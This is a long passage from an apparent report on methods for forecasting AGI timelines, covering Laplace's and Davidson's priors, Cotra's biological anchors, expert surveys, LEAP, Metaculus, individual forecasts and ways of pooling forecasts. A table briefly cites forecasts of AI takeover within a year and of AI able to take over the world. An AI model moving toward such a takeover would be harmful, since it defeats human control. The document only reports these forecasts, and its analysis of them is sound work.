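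Kwa's eight-parameter model from METR avoids the problem by leaving out time horizons. It also leaves out separate improvements in research taste and assumes AI never automates all of the work. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research was still 2032. The result depends most on how quickly research gets harder and how much effective compute it takes to automate more of the work. The date moved past 2036 only when the values for both were pessimistic.

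This is a good reply to the claim that short timelines rest entirely on an accelerating curve. But Kwa's date depends on software efficiency growing about fivefold a year, and on a guess about how much work AI can automate at a given level of effective compute. He calls most of his inputs educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

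## Estimating from base rates and from the computing power of the brain

The methods so far all start from a measure of what AI systems can do, but two older methods don't. The first estimates when AGI will arrive from how long similarly ambitious projects usually take. The second estimates when companies will be able to afford as much computation as it took to produce a human mind. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, wrote the best-known version of each in 2020 and 2021. Both versions put their central dates decades away, which now looks too late, but they spread probability over distant years more carefully than most trend forecasts do.

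### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it rose on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and initially considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. This avoids using the share of past successes as the estimate, which would give 100% and be far too confident after three sunrises.

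The same reasoning works for years of AI research, with AGI as the success. If p is known, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(N + 1). The chance of N + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(N + m + 1), and dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that m more years fail after N already have:

chance of no AGI in the next m years = (N + 1) / (N + m + 1)

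Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) therefore counted 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020. The chance of 16 more such years was 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. At the end of 2026 the count will be 70, and the rule will give a 1.4% chance of AGI in the following year and a 12% chance in the ten years to the end of 2036.

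Davidson thinks these figures are too high. The rule gives the first year of any project a 50% chance of success, so someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast, and an estimate that starts far too high is still too high after 64 years of failure. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%.

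### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone holds before considering a particular body of evidence. Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a first-year chance drawn from the history of comparable projects. If that chance is 1/X, the simplest version of his formula is

chance of AGI in the next m years = m / (X + N + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets X to 2. To choose X, Davidson looked at four reference classes (groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect).

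| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | About 1/300, though anything from 1/3,000 to 1/50 is arguable | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
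| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, which can't all be likely to arrive soon | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures falls each year | 1/170 | Least |

He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and wrote that a reasonable person's estimate could differ by a factor of three or more. He chose 1/300 partly because the first class contains only successes, which makes such projects look quicker than they are.

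If the chance of AGI in the first year is set at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. A first-year chance of 1/100 gives 9%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. The 64 years of failure hardly affect these results. They lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from six decades without it.

Calendar years are a poor unit when research effort is growing, so Davidson also counted trials by researcher-years and by the computing power used. Both were growing fast, which puts more trials into the next decade and raises the 4% estimate to 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. He gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for how well each version had predicted the failures so far. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036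 and 20% by 2100. More pessimistic inputs gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while more optimistic inputs gave 18% and 35%.

The method ignores what present systems can do, which Davidson listed as a weakness. He describes a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much research had been done and that nobody had built AGI. That person's forecast would be the same whether today's AI could finish a week of software work or could barely play chess. In 2021 Davidson thought this weakness made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were still far from AGI, but in 2026 it makes them too low. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach "useless", arguing that AI research had no clear-cut first trial whose chance of success anyone could estimate.

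Davidson answers the main objection by saying that a prior is only a starting point, to be updated with other evidence. With a first-year chance of 1/300 and 70 failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.6%, or odds of 1 to 37. If a forecaster thinks AI as capable as today's is 50 times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 50 to 37, or 57%. A first-year chance of 1/100 would give 75% instead. In both cases the result depends mostly on the factor of 50, which the forecaster has to guess because the method can't supply it.

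The prior is more useful for the years after a trend has failed. A forecaster might put 30% on AGI not arriving by the end of 2040. If it hasn't arrived by then, the trends of the 2020s must have broken, so they are little help in dividing the 30% among later years. After 84 years of failure, a prior with a first-year chance of 1/300 puts 14% of that probability between 2041 and 2100, one with a first-year chance of 1/100 puts 25% there, and Laplace's rule puts 41%. That is 4 to 12 of the 30 percentage points, with the rest going to later years or "never". These shares are rough, because a project that had come as close as AI has would be unusual in any reference class. But they are a reason not to put all the leftover probability in the 2040s just because the trend pointed to the 2030s.

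### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when a company could afford that much.

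The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so she used it to answer the first question. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in his 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, that her estimate for the brain was about 10^15 operations per second. It is much less clear what in biology corresponds to training. Cotra considered six possibilities:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to the age of 32. At 10^15 operations per second that is about 10^24, but her median was ten thousand times higher, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.
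- Three neural network anchors assume a system with the brain's processing power and as many adjustable parameters as an artificial network of that power would normally have. They differ in how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is up to 17 minutes for the short horizon, up to 12 days for the medium one and up to 32 years for the long one. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity.)
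- The genome anchor assumes the brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor is all the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each computing as much on average as a nematode worm.

For the second question, she extended three trends. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these trends would make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

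The table takes the medians and weights from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. The dates come from a simplified calculation that starts with the 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes steady growth. The last column uses the much faster growth rate that Alexander later reported.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Cotra's weight | Affordable at 2.5-fold growth | Affordable at 10.7-fold growth |
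|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 35% together with long horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 35% together with short horizon | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2065 | 2037 |
| None of these is enough | More | 10% | No date | No date |

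If the weights are added from the top, the total passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, in 2049. Cotra's full model, which gives each anchor a spread of values instead of a single one, put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 (the median) and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance by later dates, because researchers would by then have found routes other than scaling up 2020 methods. In her post announcing the draft, she warned that many of the inputs were still "very much in flux".

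*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her combined distribution for the required computing power covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubts that it should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, accepts most of the criticisms but values the method for the limits it sets. If the evolution anchor is a generous upper estimate and companies can afford that much computing power this century, AGI probably won't take much longer than that.

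The upper limit is less certain than it looks. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that rerunning evolution would also mean simulating the environments in which the animals lived, and Cotra counted only their brains. One reply is that engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed for such a simulation, perhaps by a factor of a million, and that nobody will need anywhere near as much computation as this anchor estimates anyway. The second point may well be right, but it relies on the other anchors, so it doesn't show that this one is an upper limit.

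### Which inputs turned out wrong

In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had assumed that transformative AI would have to do almost everything a remote worker can. She changed her estimate mainly because she now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the rest would soon follow. This lower requirement made her think that training on short tasks was more likely to suffice. She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

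In January 2026 Cotra estimated a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts across the board. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she argued that AI able to sustain itself without people is almost imminent.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander found that Cotra's original forecast had been close on spending and the price of computation, though it left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold that she and Davidson had expected. Davidson's 2023 extension of her model allowed for AI speeding up research, which moved the median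 from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030.

The 30% came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered that figure because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test, and nobody could yet do that for transformative AI. In the simplified calculation above, keeping the 68% would have moved the medium-horizon date from 2049 to 2043, and using 200% would have moved it to 2035. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the easiest improvements, whereas efficiency on hard tasks can rise ten times as fast.

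Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time, though his main complaint was about her reliance on ever cheaper chips. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made the more general criticism that her forecast was too confident because she had entered a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range. Her model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. A range that included 200% would have given those dates a higher probability, even if her best guess had stayed at 30%.

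Alexander finds the episode fairly encouraging, because correcting two inputs produces a date that forecasters now find plausible. But this compares one forecast with others, all of which could be wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* also objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got it wrong. Alexander thinks the anchors hardly mattered, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out, and he reports that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

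The choice of anchor matters less when effective compute grows faster. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. At 10.7-fold growth a year, companies cover that range in under 13 years, so even a large error in the estimated requirement changes the date only a little. At 2.5-fold growth, it takes nearly 33 years. If limits on money and chips slow growth to 2.5-fold a year from 2030, the date for the medium-horizon anchor moves from 2031 to 2033, the long-horizon anchor from 2034 to 2039, and the evolution anchor from 2037 to 2049, which stretches the late part of the distribution while the early part stays narrow.

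A forecaster can also update the weights as companies pass each anchor. By the faster column of the table, companies reached the lifetime anchor around the beginning of 2025 without producing transformative AI, so that anchor's 5% weight should go to the others. If they also pass the medium-horizon anchor without producing it, at least a quarter of the remaining weight will be on "none of these is enough". A forecaster can't use the brain comparison to spread that weight over particular years and has to go back to base rates to do so.

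## Collecting forecasts from experts and forecasters

Forecasters also collect other people's judgments, because a person can weigh trends, base rates and the limits on money and chips together, along with factors that no formula includes. These judgments come mostly from surveys of AI researchers, a standing panel of experts, the forecasting site Metaculus and statements by well-known individuals. Central estimates from these sources range from about 2027 to 2116. To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know who answered, what they were asked and how their answers were combined.

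### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in the previous year in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. Only 15% of those contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size. The same team's very similar 2022 survey drew on two of the six venues and had about a quarter as many participants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published in early 2026 by the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

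Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the researchers told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. The researchers fitted a full curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

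| Event | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2060 | 2047 | 38 years to 24 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2164 | 2116 | 142 years to 93 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they should also be able to do every job. Yet the researchers' date for full automation is 69 years later than their date for HLMI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. If researchers thought through the definitions, they would have to change at least one of the two dates.

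Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before answering the question about occupations, people had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or estimated when automation would be adopted, despite being instructed not to.

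The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. With the first format, the 50% point was 17 years away, in 2040. With the second, it was 34 years away, in 2057. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so the researchers weighted them equally. The well-known 2047 estimate therefore combines two answers that differ by more than the estimate moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

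That shift is more trustworthy than either date, because the wording of the questions stayed the same. The expected wait fell by 37% for HLMI and 35% for full automation, even though the forecast dates for the two are decades apart. But researchers changed their minds much less about particular abilities. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. The HLMI forecast had also barely changed in the six years before 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060.

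The surveys also covered superintelligence. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. These answers had barely changed since 2016. They imply a much slower transition from HLMI to superintelligence than Lifland's forecast in the AI Futures Model. He gave superintelligence a 60% chance within three years of an Automated Coder, an earlier milestone than HLMI.

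AI researchers know the technology and its unsolved problems, and large surveys show how widely they disagree. But they have no particular skill at forecasting, and their answers change with the wording of the question, which suggests that many of them make up a date on the spot. The surveys are evidence that informed people find both the 2030s and the next century plausible, but they are poor evidence for any particular year in between.

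### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys the same people every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it includes computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and members of the public answer the same questions. When a forecast date changes between waves, the organisers can check whether individuals changed their minds, whereas each survey by Grace and colleagues had a new set of respondents.

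In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. A single occupation where AI fell short could therefore delay AGI's arrival, and a model that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count.

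| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not given |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| Year when AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chances fall to 20% and 60%, and the median is around 2057. These unconditional figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the median answers to two separate questions.

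This date is ten years later than the one from 2023, which is odd because HLMI is in most respects a harder target than LEAP's AGI, and three years of fast progress had passed. HLMI covers physical work as well as office work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP requires AGI to be on sale and recognised by a majority of the panel, which could account for a few years of the difference. The rest is probably due to who was surveyed (LEAP includes economists and policy researchers) and how their answers were combined, because LEAP reports the median person's answer while Grace and colleagues average whole probability curves.

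The time-horizon answers can be used to check whether the panel's forecasts are consistent. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it had to double about every seven months, but to go from there to their forecast of eight hours in mid-2030, it would have to double only once every 34 months. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling time of about 15 months after 2026. METR's trend line for models since 2023 has a doubling time of 4.3 months.

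No limit on money or chips clearly takes effect before 2028, though a panelist who expected one almost at once could defend this. It seems more likely that many panelists answered the two questions without comparing them. METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. If the same caution affected the AGI forecasts, they are also too late, although the AGI question covers far more than software.

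LEAP had not asked about AGI in this form before, so the best record of how opinions have changed is a question about AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in this wave, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89. The average public rating hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

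In their latest answers, the experts put 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, for a total chance of 35% that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. They gave only about a 20% chance that AI will count as AGI by 2039. By these forecasts, someone who uses LEAP's AGI date as a deadline for preparing society would have a fair chance of being late.

In an early question, LEAP asked its experts what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. The average expert thought that 23% would choose the fastest. The institute first reported this as the probability of the fast scenario, then corrected the text after readers objected. The vote share and the probability can differ a lot, because a panelist who is certain that AI will land halfway between two scenarios might predict an even split of votes between them.

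The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June, did not include a new forecast of when AGI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could delay AGI under LEAP's definition, which requires a product on the market, without delaying the same capability inside a company.

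### Superforecasters and Metaculus

Superforecasters have moved further than the experts. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and subject experts debated long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' median probability was 1% by 2030 and about 20% by 2050, while the experts' was 3% and 45%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that 33 superforecasters answering a different question gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. By spring 2026 the LEAP superforecasters gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions differ, but superforecasters had gone from less than half the experts' probability to slightly above it.

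The case for consulting superforecasters is that they have often been right on questions whose answers are now known. Those questions mostly concerned politics and resolved within a few years. Knowing how often elections surprise people doesn't obviously help in predicting when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found superforecasters no more accurate overall than the subject experts.

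Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast at any time, so it reacts to news faster than a survey can. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the community's median forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

The question is when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced such a system. Under the site's rules, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and score highly on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems. 80,000 Hours objects that these requirements are both too hard and too easy. Robotics lags behind, so AI might do most remote jobs years before it can build the car. But the rules don't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a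 system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

A forecaster who wants a date for automated research should therefore not use the Metaculus date directly. The car requirement makes it too late and the requirements the question leaves out make it too early, with no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The trend in the forecast is more useful, as it was with the researcher surveys. Sarma and colleagues found that Metaculus forecasts had moved much earlier even on questions that include robotics.

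Crowd forecasts have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted. Forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts looked hours to years ahead, but a question about AGI could stay open for decades, which would give forecasters little chance to learn from their mistakes.

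### What individuals have forecast

Statements by individuals can be more up to date than any survey and often include reasons, but they are harder to compare because each person chooses which event to forecast. The table covers people outside the AI Futures Project. The 2025 statements by Dario Amodei, Ege Erdil and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel come from the Forethought essay. Toby Ord's statement comes from an interview with Wiblin (2026), and the November 2026 statements come from Mowshowitz. The date for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent sceptic, is second-hand, from a list in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

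| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "Most likely" in 2026–2027 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, a forecaster who worked at Epoch AI | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
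| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | 2025 | AGI, not defined | 2040 to 2050 or later |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher | November 2026 | Takeover by AI | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
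| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

In 2025 Patel expected AI that could learn a job like a person by 2032. He now expects something much more capable by 2030, so his forecast has changed by more than the two years between the dates. Amodei made two statements, a month apart, that give the same years with different confidence. "Most likely" suggests more than 50% by the end of 2027, while "possibly" could mean 20%. He commits himself more firmly to 2030, because "almost certainly" would be hard to defend if the date passed.

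Christiano's statement can't go into an average as it stands because it doesn't give a median. He told Patel that AI was on course for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover within a year, and he called for a pause. Someone who put the chance of takeover at 10% could say the same. Mowshowitz is clearer about his own view. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and nobody had come close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

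The sceptics in the table differ in what they doubt. Ord thinks AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he told Wiblin he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. Erdil's forecast is for when AI takes over all remote work, which could happen well after AI is able to do it. LeCun's date comes without a definition of the event, so it shows only that an eminent researcher was still thinking in terms of decades in 2025.

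Even sceptics now give dates that would once have seemed early. Ord cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who recalls that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant 10 to 20 years. By 2025, many defenders of long timelines were forecasting 10 to 20 years. Erdil also moved his forecast earlier between 2023 and early 2026, while Kokotajlo moved his later, so their forecasts had become closer before this year's events.

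### Interests, selection, anchoring and copying

People who run AI companies have an interest in forecasting early dates, which help them raise money and recruit staff. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that their forecasts should count as weak evidence, like those of chief executives in other industries, and that independent experts are far more conservative. The reader cited the researchers' date of 2116 for automating all jobs. The same researchers gave 2047 when the question was worded differently, and citing that date would have made the contrast much smaller. The choice of wording can therefore make the experts look either cautious or bold.

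Knowing that someone has an interest in a forecast also isn't enough to determine how much to discount it. Company leaders see unreleased models and experimental results months before anyone else. They back their forecasts with enormous spending, though mostly of other people's money. Ignoring their forecasts would throw away this information, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that these leaders were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. A sensible compromise is to give more weight to insiders' reports about present systems than to their predictions of when AGI will arrive. If they all stopped talking about automated research, that would also be informative.

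Selection affects every group, because people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to study it, join an AI company, answer a survey about its future or forecast on Metaculus. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) shows the size of the effect in one case. Müller and Bostrom asked several groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among participants in a conference on AGI and 2048 among those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

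*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 people who answered came from the AGI conference, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. Still, the median forecasts from the two conferences surveyed were only eight years apart. The choice between median and mean made a bigger difference, since the median across all groups was 2040, but a few very late answers pulled the mean to 2081.

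A number in the question can also pull answers towards it, which is called anchoring. This may explain part of the 17-year difference between the two formats in the researcher survey, since a question that mentions 50 years makes 50 years seem like a reasonable wait. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of other rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not.

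Forecasters may also tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. Sarma and colleagues call this a "moving horizon", though they warn that the evidence for it is limited. The surveys only partly fit the pattern. The predicted wait was about 27 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 45 in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. In 2026 LEAP's experts gave 2050, again 24 years away. The surveys asked different people about different events, so the repeated figure could be a coincidence, but a forecaster should still ask whether the 2026 respondents took the previous three years of rapid progress into account.

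Copying is the hardest distortion to detect, because people rarely say where a date came from. Patel was an exception. In 2025 he reproduced a curve that Todd had drawn as an illustration and wrote that it more or less represented his own uncertainty. Someone who collected both forecasts would have the same curve twice.

Forecasters can also shift in the same direction without copying each other, because they react to the same evidence. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano all gave new forecasts within weeks of METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks these updates mostly make up for earlier neglect, since the report confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast. If the true figure is nearer 1.4 times, everyone who relied on the estimate will have to push their forecasts back at the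 same time. Ten forecasts that rest on that estimate therefore support an early date much less than ten reached in different ways.

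## Averaging forecasts into one distribution

By this stage a forecaster has several possible growth rates, methods and dates from other people, and has to combine them into one arrival distribution. Forecasters usually take an average, but the result depends heavily on what they average.

### Averaging outcomes instead of inputs

In the earlier example, AI agents had to progress from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year, which is 5.64 doublings. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.6 months or 7 months. Then there is a 50% chance that AI reaches the target in about 20 months and a 50% chance that it takes about 40. A forecaster who averages the two doubling times first gets 5.3 months, and so predicts a wait of about 30 months. AI doesn't reach the target at month 30 under either doubling time, and the forecast leaves out the 50% chance of reaching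 it in about 20 months.

The answer also depends on which quantity the forecaster averages. Doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months are equivalent to rates of 0.28 and 0.14 doublings a month. Averaging those rates gives a wait of 27 months instead of 30, and averaging the two projected time horizons month by month gives about 23. A forecaster who calculates both arrival dates before combining them avoids this choice, because the dates are 20 and 40 months away however the rates are expressed.

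Keeping both possibilities also helps a forecaster update later. Suppose 21 months pass and AI has not reached the target. The faster rate was evidently wrong, so a forecaster who kept both possibilities now expects to wait another 19 months, while one who had settled on 30 months would still expect to wait only nine more months.

The same mistake is easy to make with base rates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has either a 20% or a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, and finds the two equally likely. The 20% rate gives an 89% chance within ten years and the 2% rate gives 18%, so the forecaster's overall chance should be the average of those, 54%. Averaging the annual rates first gives 11% a year, or 69% within ten years. That is too high because each year without AGI makes the lower rate more likely, and using 11% for every year ignores that evidence.

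A Monte Carlo simulation averages outcomes automatically because each run uses one complete set of inputs. People usually make the mistake when they summarise the inputs first, for example by running a model once on everybody's median settings.

### Three ways to pool forecasters

Let F_i(t) be the probability that forecaster i gives to arrival by date t, and let w_i be the weight on that forecaster, with all the weights adding up to 1. The simplest rule averages the probabilities at each date:

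F(t) = Σ w_i F_i(t)

Statisticians call the result a mixture or a linear pool. Cotra's weights on her biological anchors produce a distribution of this kind.

One can also average dates. For each probability θ, take the date t_i(θ) by which forecaster i gives that probability, and average those dates:

t(θ) = Σ w_i t_i(θ)

When θ is 50%, this is the average of the forecasters' medians.

The last rule works with odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability of its not happening. It averages the logarithms of the odds:

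log[F(t) / (1 − F(t))] = Σ w_i log[F_i(t) / (1 − F_i(t))]

Mixtures and averaged dates differ most when forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2038, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one year. Averaging their dates gives a single hump around 2033, still with a standard deviation of one year. Both of them think 2033 almost impossible. The mixture has two humps, at 2028 and 2038, and a standard deviation of about five years. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the general formula, in which the variance is the square of the standard deviation:

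variance of the mixture = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their means

Here the variance is 1 + 25 = 26, so the standard deviation is about 5.1. Averaging dates drops the second term. Howerton and colleagues, who work on epidemic forecasts, explain that using a mixture means treating the forecasts as descriptions of different possible futures, any of which could be the real one. Averaging dates means treating them as imperfect readings of one underlying distribution, so that their disagreements are errors that should cancel out.

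Averaging log odds gives more influence to forecasters who are nearly certain than averaging probabilities does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as the method's advantage. If one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some date and another gives 0.1%, the average probability is 5% and the log-odds average is 1%. If the second forecaster drops to 0.001%, the average probability stays at 5%, but the log-odds average falls to 0.1%. If any forecaster says exactly zero, the log-odds average is zero regardless of the other forecasts.

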